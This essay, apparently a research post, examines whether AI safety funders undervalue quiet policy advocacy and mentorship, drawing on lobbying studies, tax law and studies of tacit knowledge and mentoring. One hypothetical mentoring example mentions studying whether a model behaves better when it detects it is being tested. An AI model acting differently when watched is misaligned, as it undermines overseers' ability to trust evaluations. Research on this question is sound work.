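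Much relationship-based policy work consists of meetings like these, repeated until a legislator's staff start calling the adviser themselves. Advisers also sit on standards bodies such as ISO, whose committees agree on technical rules that companies and regulators may later adopt. One academic who advises the OECD and several governments describes this as tedious work that big companies pay people to do full-time, so that the standards suit the company. In AI safety, a few people do it alongside their other jobs. Funders can also help place experts in government, for instance by paying an engineer's salary for a year in a senator's office. The same academic reported that the European Union's AI Office, which implements much of the EU's AI law, was struggling to fill its posts.

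### Why it leaves so little trace

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, begins with a success from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for the task force about what might happen to the Soviet arsenal of more than 27,000 weapons. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had "an astounding effect". After the meeting, Carter and three Senate aides stayed behind to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act. By 2013 the programme it created had helped dismantle or eliminate more than 7,600 warheads.

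An outsider can easily find the report and the law, and might conclude that one led to the other. We know about the arranged meeting and the drafting session only because people who were there described them later. Even with their accounts, the credit is unclear, because the senators and their aides were already working on a similar plan when Carter briefed them. The foundations' money achieved little if they would have passed much the same bill without him, but it was one of the best uses of philanthropic money on record if his briefing won over the other senators.

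Confidentiality makes the problem worse. Legislative staff talk frankly to an adviser only if they trust her not to repeat what they say, so she can't show a funder her best evidence.

Publicity can also help opponents. According to Green-Lowe, some groups that work on catastrophic AI risk present themselves as ordinary think tanks with many interests, partly to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thinks this is a mistake, because it gives officials no special reason to call the group in an AI emergency, and good reason to distrust it if they see through the disguise. Someone at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund's association with effective altruism also made its policy grants hard to publicise. Critics who count a fund's published grants may therefore underestimate how much policy work it supports, just as funders may underestimate policy work that isn't publicised.

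### Counting researchers and advocates

In 2025 Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He looked through organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages and sorted people mostly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did.

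He left out technical alignment researchers, field-builders, government employees, most professors and students, and anyone who seemed to want no governance of AI beyond what companies choose for themselves. He also left out researchers based in Britain, although many of them work on questions that matter to American policy. He says some of his decisions were snap judgments.

Green-Lowe had a stake in the result, since most of AI safety's institutional funders had refused to support his group and he was arguing that they should fund more advocacy. He kept the list of names private because many people in the field value discretion, and offered to show it only to people he trusted. He thought anyone could rebuild it from public information in a few hours, but until someone does, nobody else can check how he sorted the difficult cases.

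Simple changes to his assumptions give some idea of how reliable the ratio is.

| Assumption | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add his own group's 10 staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
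| Researchers spend 30% of their time on advocacy and are equally effective at it | 141.75 | 116.5 | 1.2 |

The ratio hardly depends on which organisations Green-Lowe included, but it depends a lot on how researchers spend their time. He considered the fourth row himself and thought it generous. He asks researchers who believe they influence policy which officials they have talked to this month and what those officials will do differently. These are good questions, but he didn't survey researchers to answer them. A think tank fellow in Washington may spend many afternoons with congressional staff, and a charity that is allowed to lobby only a little has a reason to avoid job titles that sound like lobbying. Job titles are a legible proxy for what people do, but they probably undercount advocacy.

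### Carpenters and surveyors

Green-Lowe argues that people who do a job should outnumber those who help them do it better. A building site with 1,000 builders should have a surveyor to lay out the plots, but if there are only two builders, neither should become a full-time surveyor. He sorts AI governance work by its distance from the decision, starting with the closest: officials who make the rules, advocates who try to persuade them, people who draft bills for the advocates, people who comment on other people's proposals, and theorists. He places a 73-page RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction in the last group, because it mostly recommends more research and contains no request for any particular official to act.

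A simple model makes his argument more exact. Suppose the field's influence is *A* × *R*^*b*, where *A* is the number of advocates, *R* is the number of researchers, and *b* measures how much research helps each advocate. If an advocate and a researcher cost the same to employ, influence is highest when *R*/*A* = *b*. Three researchers per advocate is therefore the best mix only if *b* is 3. Doubling the number of researchers would then make every advocate eight times as effective, which is very hard to believe. If doubling the number of researchers made each advocate about 40% more effective, *b* would be 0.5, and the field should have two advocates for every researcher.

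So Green-Lowe is right if research is useful only to these 56 or so advocates. But legislative staff, civil servants, journalists and AI companies also read research, so they belong in *A* too. He accepts a version of this point when he agrees that a study can be enormously valuable if a million doctors might use it. Some organisations also have good reason to employ more support staff than people at the front, as an air force does when it employs far more mechanics than fighter pilots.

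Papers also last longer than meetings, but this partly supports his case, because advocates can still use old papers. He lists eleven policy ideas that researchers had proposed, often years before, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to decision-makers. Another paper would probably help those ideas less than a person willing to take them to Congress.

A more serious problem is that the formula counts research only as making advocates more effective, when it can also change which policy they ask for. If that policy is harmful, making them more effective is bad. Green-Lowe isn't very worried about this risk, because he thinks almost any AI governance policy would be a major improvement on having none.

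### Uncertainty about which policies help

In 2020 Open Philanthropy was much less sure whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would help. It might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. The foundation called this "sign uncertainty" because it didn't know whether success would have a positive or negative effect.

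The foundation used two imaginary grants of $1 million each to show how the risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The second has the same chance of producing 100 units of benefit but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it is worth 20 on average. Hits-based giving can tolerate many grants that do nothing, but harmful grants offset the gains from successful ones. The foundation had encountered this problem more often in governance than in grants for technical alignment research.

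Uncertainty about whether policy advice helps or harms is a separate problem from legibility bias. A funder who could watch every meeting and measure an adviser's influence exactly would still need to know whether her advice was good, because more influence makes bad advice more harmful.

But this reason should have weakened over time. In 2020 the foundation had no concrete list of policy goals that it expected to reduce the risk. By October 2025 it was advertising for policy advisers who might start by working on four goals: more transparency about what the most advanced systems can do, security standards for those systems, tests for national security risks, and a government better able to anticipate such risks. A funder with goals this specific has reason to shift money from research on which goals to pursue to people who can persuade officials to adopt them.

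### Who reads the applications

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because most of their staff had been researchers. In another count, he looked at public biographies of people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted people as experts in political advocacy only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years and had some experience directly trying to persuade people to take a political position.

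He found one clear expert. He counted five uncertain cases, including posts that Longview hadn't yet filled, as half an expert each, and ten people with minor political experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total of five experts. He counted researchers in a similar way and got 19, or 3.8 for every expert.

The ratio depends heavily on the weights. Counting only the clear expert against the 15 people with mainly research backgrounds gives a ratio of 15 to 1, but 16 of the 31 people and posts in his tally had, or might have had, at least some political experience. His researcher category also included recent graduates, and he couldn't count the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators.

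Green-Lowe thought it telling that the ratio among grantmakers was so close to the ratio in the field. The ratios may also be similar because funders hire from the field. If most people in AI governance are researchers, most grantmakers who come from it will be too, whatever they think of advocacy.

The count is still useful evidence for the first premise of the charge, that evaluators can assess some kinds of work better than others. A former researcher can judge a paper in an afternoon but may have little idea whether a meeting with a committee's chief counsel went well. Funders ask outsiders for advice, but Green-Lowe believes many of these advisers are quite junior, such as people on their first congressional fellowship, and that grantmakers can easily ignore them.

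### Why funders refused the Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe published several of his rejection letters. Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. It thought the group's lobbying record was better than it had first believed, though still too weak to justify a grant. This suggests that the funder's first estimate, made when it knew less about the work, was too low. If the funder had stopped there, the group could fairly have complained of legibility bias. But the funder gathered more information over several months, raised its estimate and still refused, as a fair evaluator might.

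A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund who had worked at the Center for AI Policy until February 2024 thought that political advocacy in general was unpromising and that the group wasn't getting the results he wanted. He offered to write Green-Lowe a detailed criticism but never sent one. He may have been wrong, but he had seen the work from inside, so its low visibility can't easily explain his opinion. Another manager at the fund objected to the group's public message, which anyone could read. This manager worried that the group was blurring the line between unreliable AI and AI that kills everyone, and that it would give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe denied this and pointed to three articles that stated the extreme risks plainly.

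An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that they were not a Washington insider and relied mainly on what people there said. This leaves more room for legibility bias, because an evaluator who can't judge the work has to rely on other people's opinions, and groups with well-placed friends will do better. Longview wrote that the group was doing good work but that Longview's donors had too many promising opportunities to fund them all.

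None of the letters contained scores or targets, so Green-Lowe couldn't tell what would have been enough. Vague refusals aren't limited to advocacy groups. Apart Research, which runs research programmes, also complained that Open Philanthropy had reviewed its grants too lightly and hadn't given it a chance to answer doubts. The Center for AI Policy, which had cost about $2 million, shut down in 2025.

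The fund that worried about publicity also said it made few policy grants because it received few applications for them. There were already many good policy organisations, so newcomers could take jobs at them instead of seeking grants to work alone. This isn't bias, although some people may not apply because they expect to be rejected. The academic who advises the OECD has sat on funding panels and thinks that even well-placed people struggle to get support for behind-the-scenes work, and that funders find such work much harder to assess than something as visible as *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. This is the most direct testimony that funders are biased, but it comes from someone who does this work and would like funders to value it more.

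### Lobbying and the tax code

Open Philanthropy also told Green-Lowe that it held groups like his to an especially high bar because of their legal form. American charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can do only limited lobbying and can't take part in election campaigns, according to Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. A "social welfare organisation" under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, and can campaign if that isn't its main activity. But donors generally can't deduct gifts to it as charitable contributions, as the IRS explains in *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*.

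Suppose a deduction saves a donor 35 cents on every dollar she gives to charity. A $1 million gift then costs her $650,000. For the same cost, she could give a 501(c)(4) group only $650,000, so the group would have to do about 54% more good per dollar to be the better choice.

She could instead give to a charity that does some lobbying. Charities can choose a numerical limit, under which lobbying can make up 20% of the first $500,000 they spend, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of anything above that. A charity that spends $2 million could therefore spend $250,000 of it on lobbying without paying a penalty tax. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. Fewer than 2% of eligible charities choose this limit. The rest must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their work, and because that phrase has no clear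 definition, cautious managers may lobby less than the law allows.

Private foundations face tighter rules. A foundation owes tax on what it spends on lobbying, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. It can give general support to a charity that lobbies a little, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. If it funds a 501(c)(4) group, it must make sure the group uses the money as agreed, get full reports from the group and pass the details on to the government, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*.

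These costs would remain even if funders could see everything advocates did, so a higher bar for 501(c)(4) groups isn't legibility bias. It can look very similar from outside, though, because the law favours published research. Nonpartisan analysis usually doesn't count as lobbying, so a charity can spend its whole budget on it.

The tax rule also doesn't explain why funders would neglect policy work that isn't lobbying. Chung notes that testifying at a legislature's official request generally isn't lobbying, and neither is contacting an executive agency about something other than legislation. A charity could therefore brief regulators, explain AI to congressional staff without discussing a bill, or send people to standards meetings.

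### What lobbyists' clients pay for

Commercial clients spend large sums on relationships. *The Power of K Street*, by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, summarises their research on lobbyists who used to work for members of Congress. Such lobbyists often say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure rather than their connections. Knowledge and connections are hard to separate, because a capable person may have both.

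The researchers therefore looked at what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left Congress. The lobbyist knew as much about policy as before but had lost a contact in office. On average, the lobbyist's revenue fell by more than 20%, or $177,000 a year for a typical practice, and the loss lasted at least three years. The loss was larger when the departing politician was a senator or had more seniority. The drop came abruptly at the departure, so it is unlikely that these lobbyists were simply in decline along with their bosses.

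This is good evidence that clients value a personal connection for its own sake. The lobbyists kept most of their revenue, so clients apparently pay for expertise and other contacts too. But revenue can't show whether lobbyists changed any laws. Clients face the same problem as AI safety funders. They can't see what a legislator would have done without the lobbying, so some may be wasting their money. Even effective lobbying may only move money from the public to the client.

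The study also suggests that funders have a fair reason to discount relationships, which can disappear in one election. An adviser who depends on a single senator can lose much of her influence when that senator leaves office, while a published analysis remains available to the next senator's staff. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues describe a study by Eggers in which lobbyists with Democratic connections took a larger share of revenue when Democrats held Congress and the White House. A funder should probably value an adviser with several contacts in both parties more highly than one with a very close friend in power.

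The researchers could study this only because a 1995 law requires American lobbyists to report their clients and fees. They could not have done the same study in Britain. AI safety advisers who don't have to register leave no such record in either country.

### Judging the advocate instead of the act

In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions. Both campaigns spent years building coalitions, persuading businesses and reaching the public. In 2010 Congress passed health care reform, while the climate legislation never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. A funder who copied the winning campaign could therefore be copying things that had nothing to do with its success.

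Methods also stop working once opponents learn to counter them. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show public support, but it became nearly useless when everybody did it. Interim goals can also be misleading, because a small early victory may let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, or may alert opponents. Several groups usually contribute to any success, and each has a reason to claim its own work was decisive.

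For these reasons, Teles and Schmitt recommend judging advocates over many years rather than campaign by campaign. They say a funder should ask whether an organisation notices political changes early, attracts good people and changes its tactics when they fail. The funder should also make many different bets and judge them together. It should find out whom others in the same policy network listen to, remembering that rivals will be too harsh and friends too kind. Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who learns from unreliable sources by knowing how each one tends to mislead.

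Teles and Schmitt's advice partly supports Green-Lowe and partly contradicts him. It makes his complaint about grantmakers' backgrounds more serious, because this sort of judgment takes long experience of politics. But he also wants funders to score applications against written criteria, and Teles and Schmitt think formal measures mostly create an appearance of objectivity. On their view, Open Philanthropy was entitled to reject his group without numbers, based on a judgment of its political skill, provided the people judging it knew politics well.

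Their evidence consists of examples, and Schmitt had been a policy director at a large foundation, which gave him a professional reason to think well of experienced judgment. Trusting judgment also makes it harder to catch a grantmaker who favours friends. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a middle course. It lists nine conditions for a successful campaign, such as effective champions and good timing, which an expert can use to check their intuition.

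### Policy money and policy jobs in 2026

AI safety donors spent heavily on American politics in 2026. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that favours stronger AI oversight, said by the end of June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The $80 million is 40 times what the Center for AI Policy had cost. A spokesman said that Anthropic's gift was to educate the public, not for election work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

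By late June, "pro-safety" committees had spent nearly $28 million on elections and "pro-innovation" committees had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). The industry's side still had far more money in reserve. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put political giving by AI developers and leading individuals at over $180 million, but that total includes Anthropic's giving, so part of it went to the safety side.

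Such large gifts to groups that lobby and campaign suggest that the lack of a tax deduction doesn't stop donors who think the cause is urgent enough. They also count against the idea that AI safety donors will pay only for papers. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* lists employees of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving among the people who donated their own money directly to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, or to Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass a similar law in California.

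Election spending, however, is much more legible than quiet advice. Anyone can see who won, although it is hard to say why. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Bores lost his primary for Congress despite heavy spending by safety groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost in November. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the group has an interest in saying so, and candidates lose for many reasons unrelated to AI. A donor who likes visible results could pay for election advertisements and overlook an adviser who spends two years answering one committee's questions.

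Funders' hiring is better evidence of how they view that adviser. In autumn 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* sought applicants with strong relationships in Washington and a record of changing federal policy. The advertisement said that the job "isn't a research position" and that a shortage of staff was the main limit on Coefficient Giving's American policy work. Advisers who chose to make grants could expect to direct $10 million to $30 million in their first year. A few months later, Coefficient Giving's *PO/SPO, Strategic Communications* sought a grantmaker with at least five years' experience in fields such as advocacy or election campaigns, and did not require experience in philanthropy. In mid-2026, Coefficient Giving appointed Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, as its first managing director of public policy.

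In *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, Longview Philanthropy advertised for one to three people to make grants in American AI policy. It listed work in a congressional office, a political campaign or an advocacy group among the useful backgrounds, alongside think tanks and AI companies. It also wanted candidates who could estimate cost-effectiveness.

The job advertisements show that these funders were now looking for much of the political experience that Green-Lowe had said they lacked, though the people they hire may turn out to be former researchers. Open Philanthropy had begun seeking such experience before he published his criticism. It hired a government expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund his group, the Center for AI Policy. The Center had closed before either funder advertised these later jobs.

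## Passing on skills that cannot be written down

An experienced policy adviser can often tell that a legislator's staff have stopped listening, but she would struggle to explain how she knows. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) points out that people who ride a bicycle can't say how they keep their balance, and that some are completely wrong about how they do it.

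Polanyi thought that scientists depend on such knowledge too, and that newcomers get it by watching a master at work. In a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he adds that an apprentice picks up rules the master doesn't know he is following, and that this requires imitating the master somewhat uncritically. An apprentice who learns this way presumably picks up some of the master's mistakes too.

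If research skill passes from person to person, the time AI safety researchers spend with newcomers is worth more than anyone could tell from a list of papers. The best-known evidence that it does comes from scientists' attempts to build a laser.

### The laser nobody could build from a paper

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how other laboratories learned to make one. He found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, interviewed their staff, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

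Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff with a laboratory that already had one. Of the 12 main transfers of knowledge he traced, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. Go-betweens were no help unless they had built the laser themselves. Twice, people described failing to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

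The articles left out details that turned out to matter. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long and had too much inductance for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

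Written instructions could also lead scientists to aim for more precision than they needed. One British laboratory had equations for the shape of the electrodes and thought it had to cut them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article proves you have built the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't always volunteer what the visitors hadn't thought to ask.

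This is one device in one new field, and Collins admits that he chose a case unusually well suited to his argument. Better instructions might also have helped. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow the article still telephoned the authors first, and changed its electrode material as a result. When Collins wrote, he didn't yet know whether the laboratory's laser would work.

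### What nobody wrote down and what nobody can

Collins later decided he had been using "tacit" for several different things. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls knowledge "relational" if it is tacit for no deep reason, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to be told. "Somatic" knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. "Collective" knowledge belongs to a group, and people get it only by living among those who have it. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks it can't judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable.

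By his own account, much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that someone could have written it down, as with the length of the wire. The case is therefore good evidence that scientists leave important things out of papers, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have included them. A funder can get relational knowledge recorded quite cheaply by paying a good researcher to write a handbook. Only knowledge that can't be written down has to be passed from master to apprentice for as long as people need the skill.

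The laboratory visits in Collins (2001), *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, are closer to an apprenticeship. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for a very long time once disturbed. They had measured Q values, the usual scale for this, of up to 400 million. Until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

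In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian visitor left a crystal behind, and the team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it without getting above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and told them this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another, and after a week of very long days they passed 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had clearly passed to him.

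The Glasgow scientists had believed the Russian results since 1998, before they saw a high reading. They trusted the visitor because they had watched him work and seen him correctly predict when a change to the apparatus would make things worse. Collins remarks that in a study of the paranormal, people would take the story about the wrong crystal as nearly a disproof. The team's trust turned out to be justified, but a funder who had only the readings and the emails would have had good reason to stop paying.

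### Students who lost their professors

Case studies can show how skill passes between people, but not how much difference a good teacher makes. Simply comparing the students of different teachers doesn't help much either, because the best students usually go to the best teachers and might have succeeded anyway.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, avoided this problem by studying mathematics departments in Nazi Germany. In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors because they were Jewish or it considered them politically unreliable. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors had produced about 47% of the field's output in leading journals, weighted by citations. Some departments therefore suddenly became much worse for reasons unrelated to their students' talent.

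Waldinger followed 690 people who received doctorates between 1923 and 1938 and compared how results changed in departments that had lost good professors and in those that hadn't. He measured a department's quality by how often, on average, later work cited its professors. The last column below gives the estimated effect of raising that quality by one standard deviation.

| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of better faculty |
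|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and good professors choosing good students can't easily explain them. Selection may still explain a little, because German students changed university often and the best may have avoided the damaged departments after 1933. Jewish students also left the country, but the results held when Waldinger excluded them. Losing a professor might also harm a student by interrupting her work. But some departments lost professors who were cited less than their colleagues, which raised average quality, and these cases help to separate the effect of disruption from that of quality.

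The study is less informative about what the professors gave their students. Its main measure is an average for the whole department, although Times Higher Education presented it as a finding about highly cited supervisors. Students may also have lost contacts and references as well as teaching. A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local department mattered a great deal to doctoral students but did not affect established professors' productivity. One would expect this if tacit skill passes mainly to people who don't have it yet, but the study's own explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a network outside their university.

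### Students of future prizewinners

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) studied individual mentors, using data on 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It matched mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year when one of them won a scientific prize. Students who had graduated before then couldn't have chosen their mentor because of the prize. If the future prizewinner's students did better than the others, the mentor may have passed on an ability that wasn't yet visible in any record.

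| Outcome for the protégé | Raw ratio | After statistical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| "Superstar" (both of these, and in the top quarter for citations) | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The table gives the chances of a future prizewinner's student relative to those of other mentors' students. Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) reported that future prizewinners' students were almost six times more likely to become superstars, which is close to the raw figure. The controls remove most of that advantage, and may remove too much, since they include the student's own citations, which a good mentor might well increase.

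Selection could account for some of what remains. Students can notice things about a mentor that no database records, and a student with good judgement may recognise the same quality in a mentor years before a prize committee does. But the two groups of students got similar first jobs, and the future prizewinners' students had weaker records for about ten years, with 28 citations a year compared with 37, before moving ahead. That is hard to explain if they were simply more talented from the start. They may, however, have been the kind of people who like difficult problems and succeed late whoever teaches them.

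Prizes also depend on personal connections. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes research in which honours stayed within narrow networks of scientists and their former students. Ma and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this. Having a mentor in the National Academy of Sciences, whose members elect new ones, roughly doubled a student's odds of election, a bigger effect than having a future prizewinner as a mentor.

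Ordinary mentoring probably does much less than these figures suggest. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a review of 166 studies that found a correlation of only 0.19 between having a mentor and academic success. Waldinger provides the best evidence that good surroundings cause success. It is plausible but unproved that a particular mentor's tacit skill is responsible.

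The ten-year delay makes evaluation difficult, because a funder who had compared the two groups of students after five years would have preferred the wrong mentors. MATS has existed for less than ten years, so evaluators can't yet make a ten-year comparison of its students.

### Research taste

Ma and colleagues think the prizewinners passed on skills such as choosing problems and framing questions. These skills resemble research taste, the judgement about which problem or experiment to pursue.

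Suppose a student wants to know whether a model behaves better when it detects signs that it is being tested. In the first week she brings her mentor six ideas for experiments. He asks her to rank them before he reveals his own ranking, and they discuss where the two rankings differ. Her favourite would give a neat graph, but he thinks the result wouldn't change anyone's mind.

By the third week she has found a large effect. He asks her to read 50 of the model's answers before she runs anything else, and she discovers that her question had revealed the right answer. In the sixth week the corrected effect is small. She wants another month to look for a bigger one, and he advises her to stop. By the tenth week she can predict most of his objections before the meeting, and she has dropped two ideas without asking him.

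Much of what a mentor teaches could go into a handbook, such as the advice to read the model's answers. He may also know from an unpublished attempt two years ago that an idea fails, which is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. Deciding whether an effect is too small to pursue is harder to put into rules, because it depends on the experiment, the deadline and what other researchers already believe. A student can learn this from many examples, but one working alone may face only a few such decisions a year and wait months to find out whether she was right. A mentor who supervises several projects can show her more cases and tell her the same afternoon what he would do.

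Skill is harder to recognise in alignment research than in the laser and sapphire cases. A laser either works or doesn't, so everyone could tell which laboratories had a skill worth learning. Alignment mentors, like grantmakers, rarely learn whether the work they favour makes a catastrophe less likely. Good mentoring could therefore spread a mistaken view of the field efficiently, which is a reason to have students learn from more than one mentor.

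### What a mentor gives up

Suppose a mentor spends four hours a week with a student for 25 weeks, or 100 hours. If each of her papers takes 500 hours of research, she does a fifth of a paper less research. The mentoring must improve the student's later work enough to make up for that loss to the field.

In the simplest case, the student goes on to write one paper a year for five years, each as valuable as one of the mentor's. Each row of the table adds a less favourable assumption to those above it.

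| Assumption added | Student's later work, in mentor's papers | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One equally good paper a year for five years | 5 | 4% |
| The student's papers are worth half as much | 2.5 | 8% |
| Only half of students stay in research | 1.25 | 16% |
| Those who stay have two useful years, not five | 0.5 | 40% |

It seems easy for a decent mentor to improve a student's work by 4% or 8%, while a 40% improvement would take an exceptional mentor. The mentor's contribution also depends on what the student would have done otherwise. If another mentor would have taken her and improved her work by 15%, a mentor who improves it by 20% has added only 5 percentage points.

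Teaching may take fewer than 100 hours away from the mentor's research, because a student who runs experiments for the mentor's project gives back some of the time. If she saves the mentor 100 hours, the mentor loses no research time overall.

Each student also gets less attention as a mentor takes on more of them. In Ma and colleagues' data, mentors with more students had less successful ones. If a mentor can improve the work of five students by 20% each, but of six by only 16% each, adding the sixth slightly lowers the total improvement, from 100 points to 96. A programme that wants more fellows therefore needs more mentors, rather than more students for each current mentor.

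### Who credits the hours

In the second row of the table, if five students each improve by 20%, the field gains the equivalent of 2.5 of the mentor's papers and loses one. But the mentor's record is one paper shorter, and the gains appear in other people's records several years later, so a hiring committee that counts papers will see only the loss. This is the multitask problem again, and it would exist even if everyone on the committee valued teaching.

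Joint papers reduce the problem. If five students each write one paper with their mentor, she loses one paper of her own and gains five, so a committee may give her too much credit. But she gets this credit only for mentoring that ends in a joint paper. If she persuades a student to abandon a bad project or join another group, she is at most thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, as the helpful immunologists in Oettl's study were.

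Joint authorship also gives a mentor a reason to keep students on her own topics. Ma and colleagues found that protégés did best when they studied different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Some of that may be because people who leave research soon after a doctorate have written most of their few papers with their supervisors. But if independence does help, the most useful mentoring may be the kind that adds least to the mentor's publication list.

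Deng, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Mentorship as Scientific Leaders*, call mentorship "overlooked and underappreciated" in scientific training, though this is the opinion of a group of chemists who came together through a leadership programme. By contrast, Ma and colleagues infer that universities partly judge staff on mentoring, citing a study in which 47% of medical researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health had received money for it. That inference is a little generous, because a grant can pay for a mentor's time even if promotion committees don't consider how she used it.

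Funders value mentoring programmes in AI safety, and the rapid growth in applications to mentor at MATS suggests that mentoring does not badly damage a career. People may volunteer because they enjoy it, want help with their projects or hope to hire the best students. An AI company pays for the hours its researchers spend mentoring, but it can benefit in the same way because it may later hire the students.

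A mentoring programme can get funding without its mentors getting credit. The programme can report how many fellows it had and how many papers they wrote, but an employer choosing between two researchers may not know which of them taught those fellows. There is little evidence on how AI safety employers weigh mentoring, so the claim that it is neglected is plausible for individual mentors but weak for the programmes that organise them.

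### Courses, code and AI systems

The need for apprenticeship may be temporary. Collins describes several ways a difficult technique becomes routine. Scientists talk to each other and learn what they had left unsaid. As they understand the technique better, they can explain parts of it they used to do without noticing. The skill can also spread until plenty of people have it. Eventually somebody may package the technique so that users don't need the skill. This happened with the TEA laser, which two Canadian firms were soon manufacturing. One British laboratory that had failed to build its own bought one.

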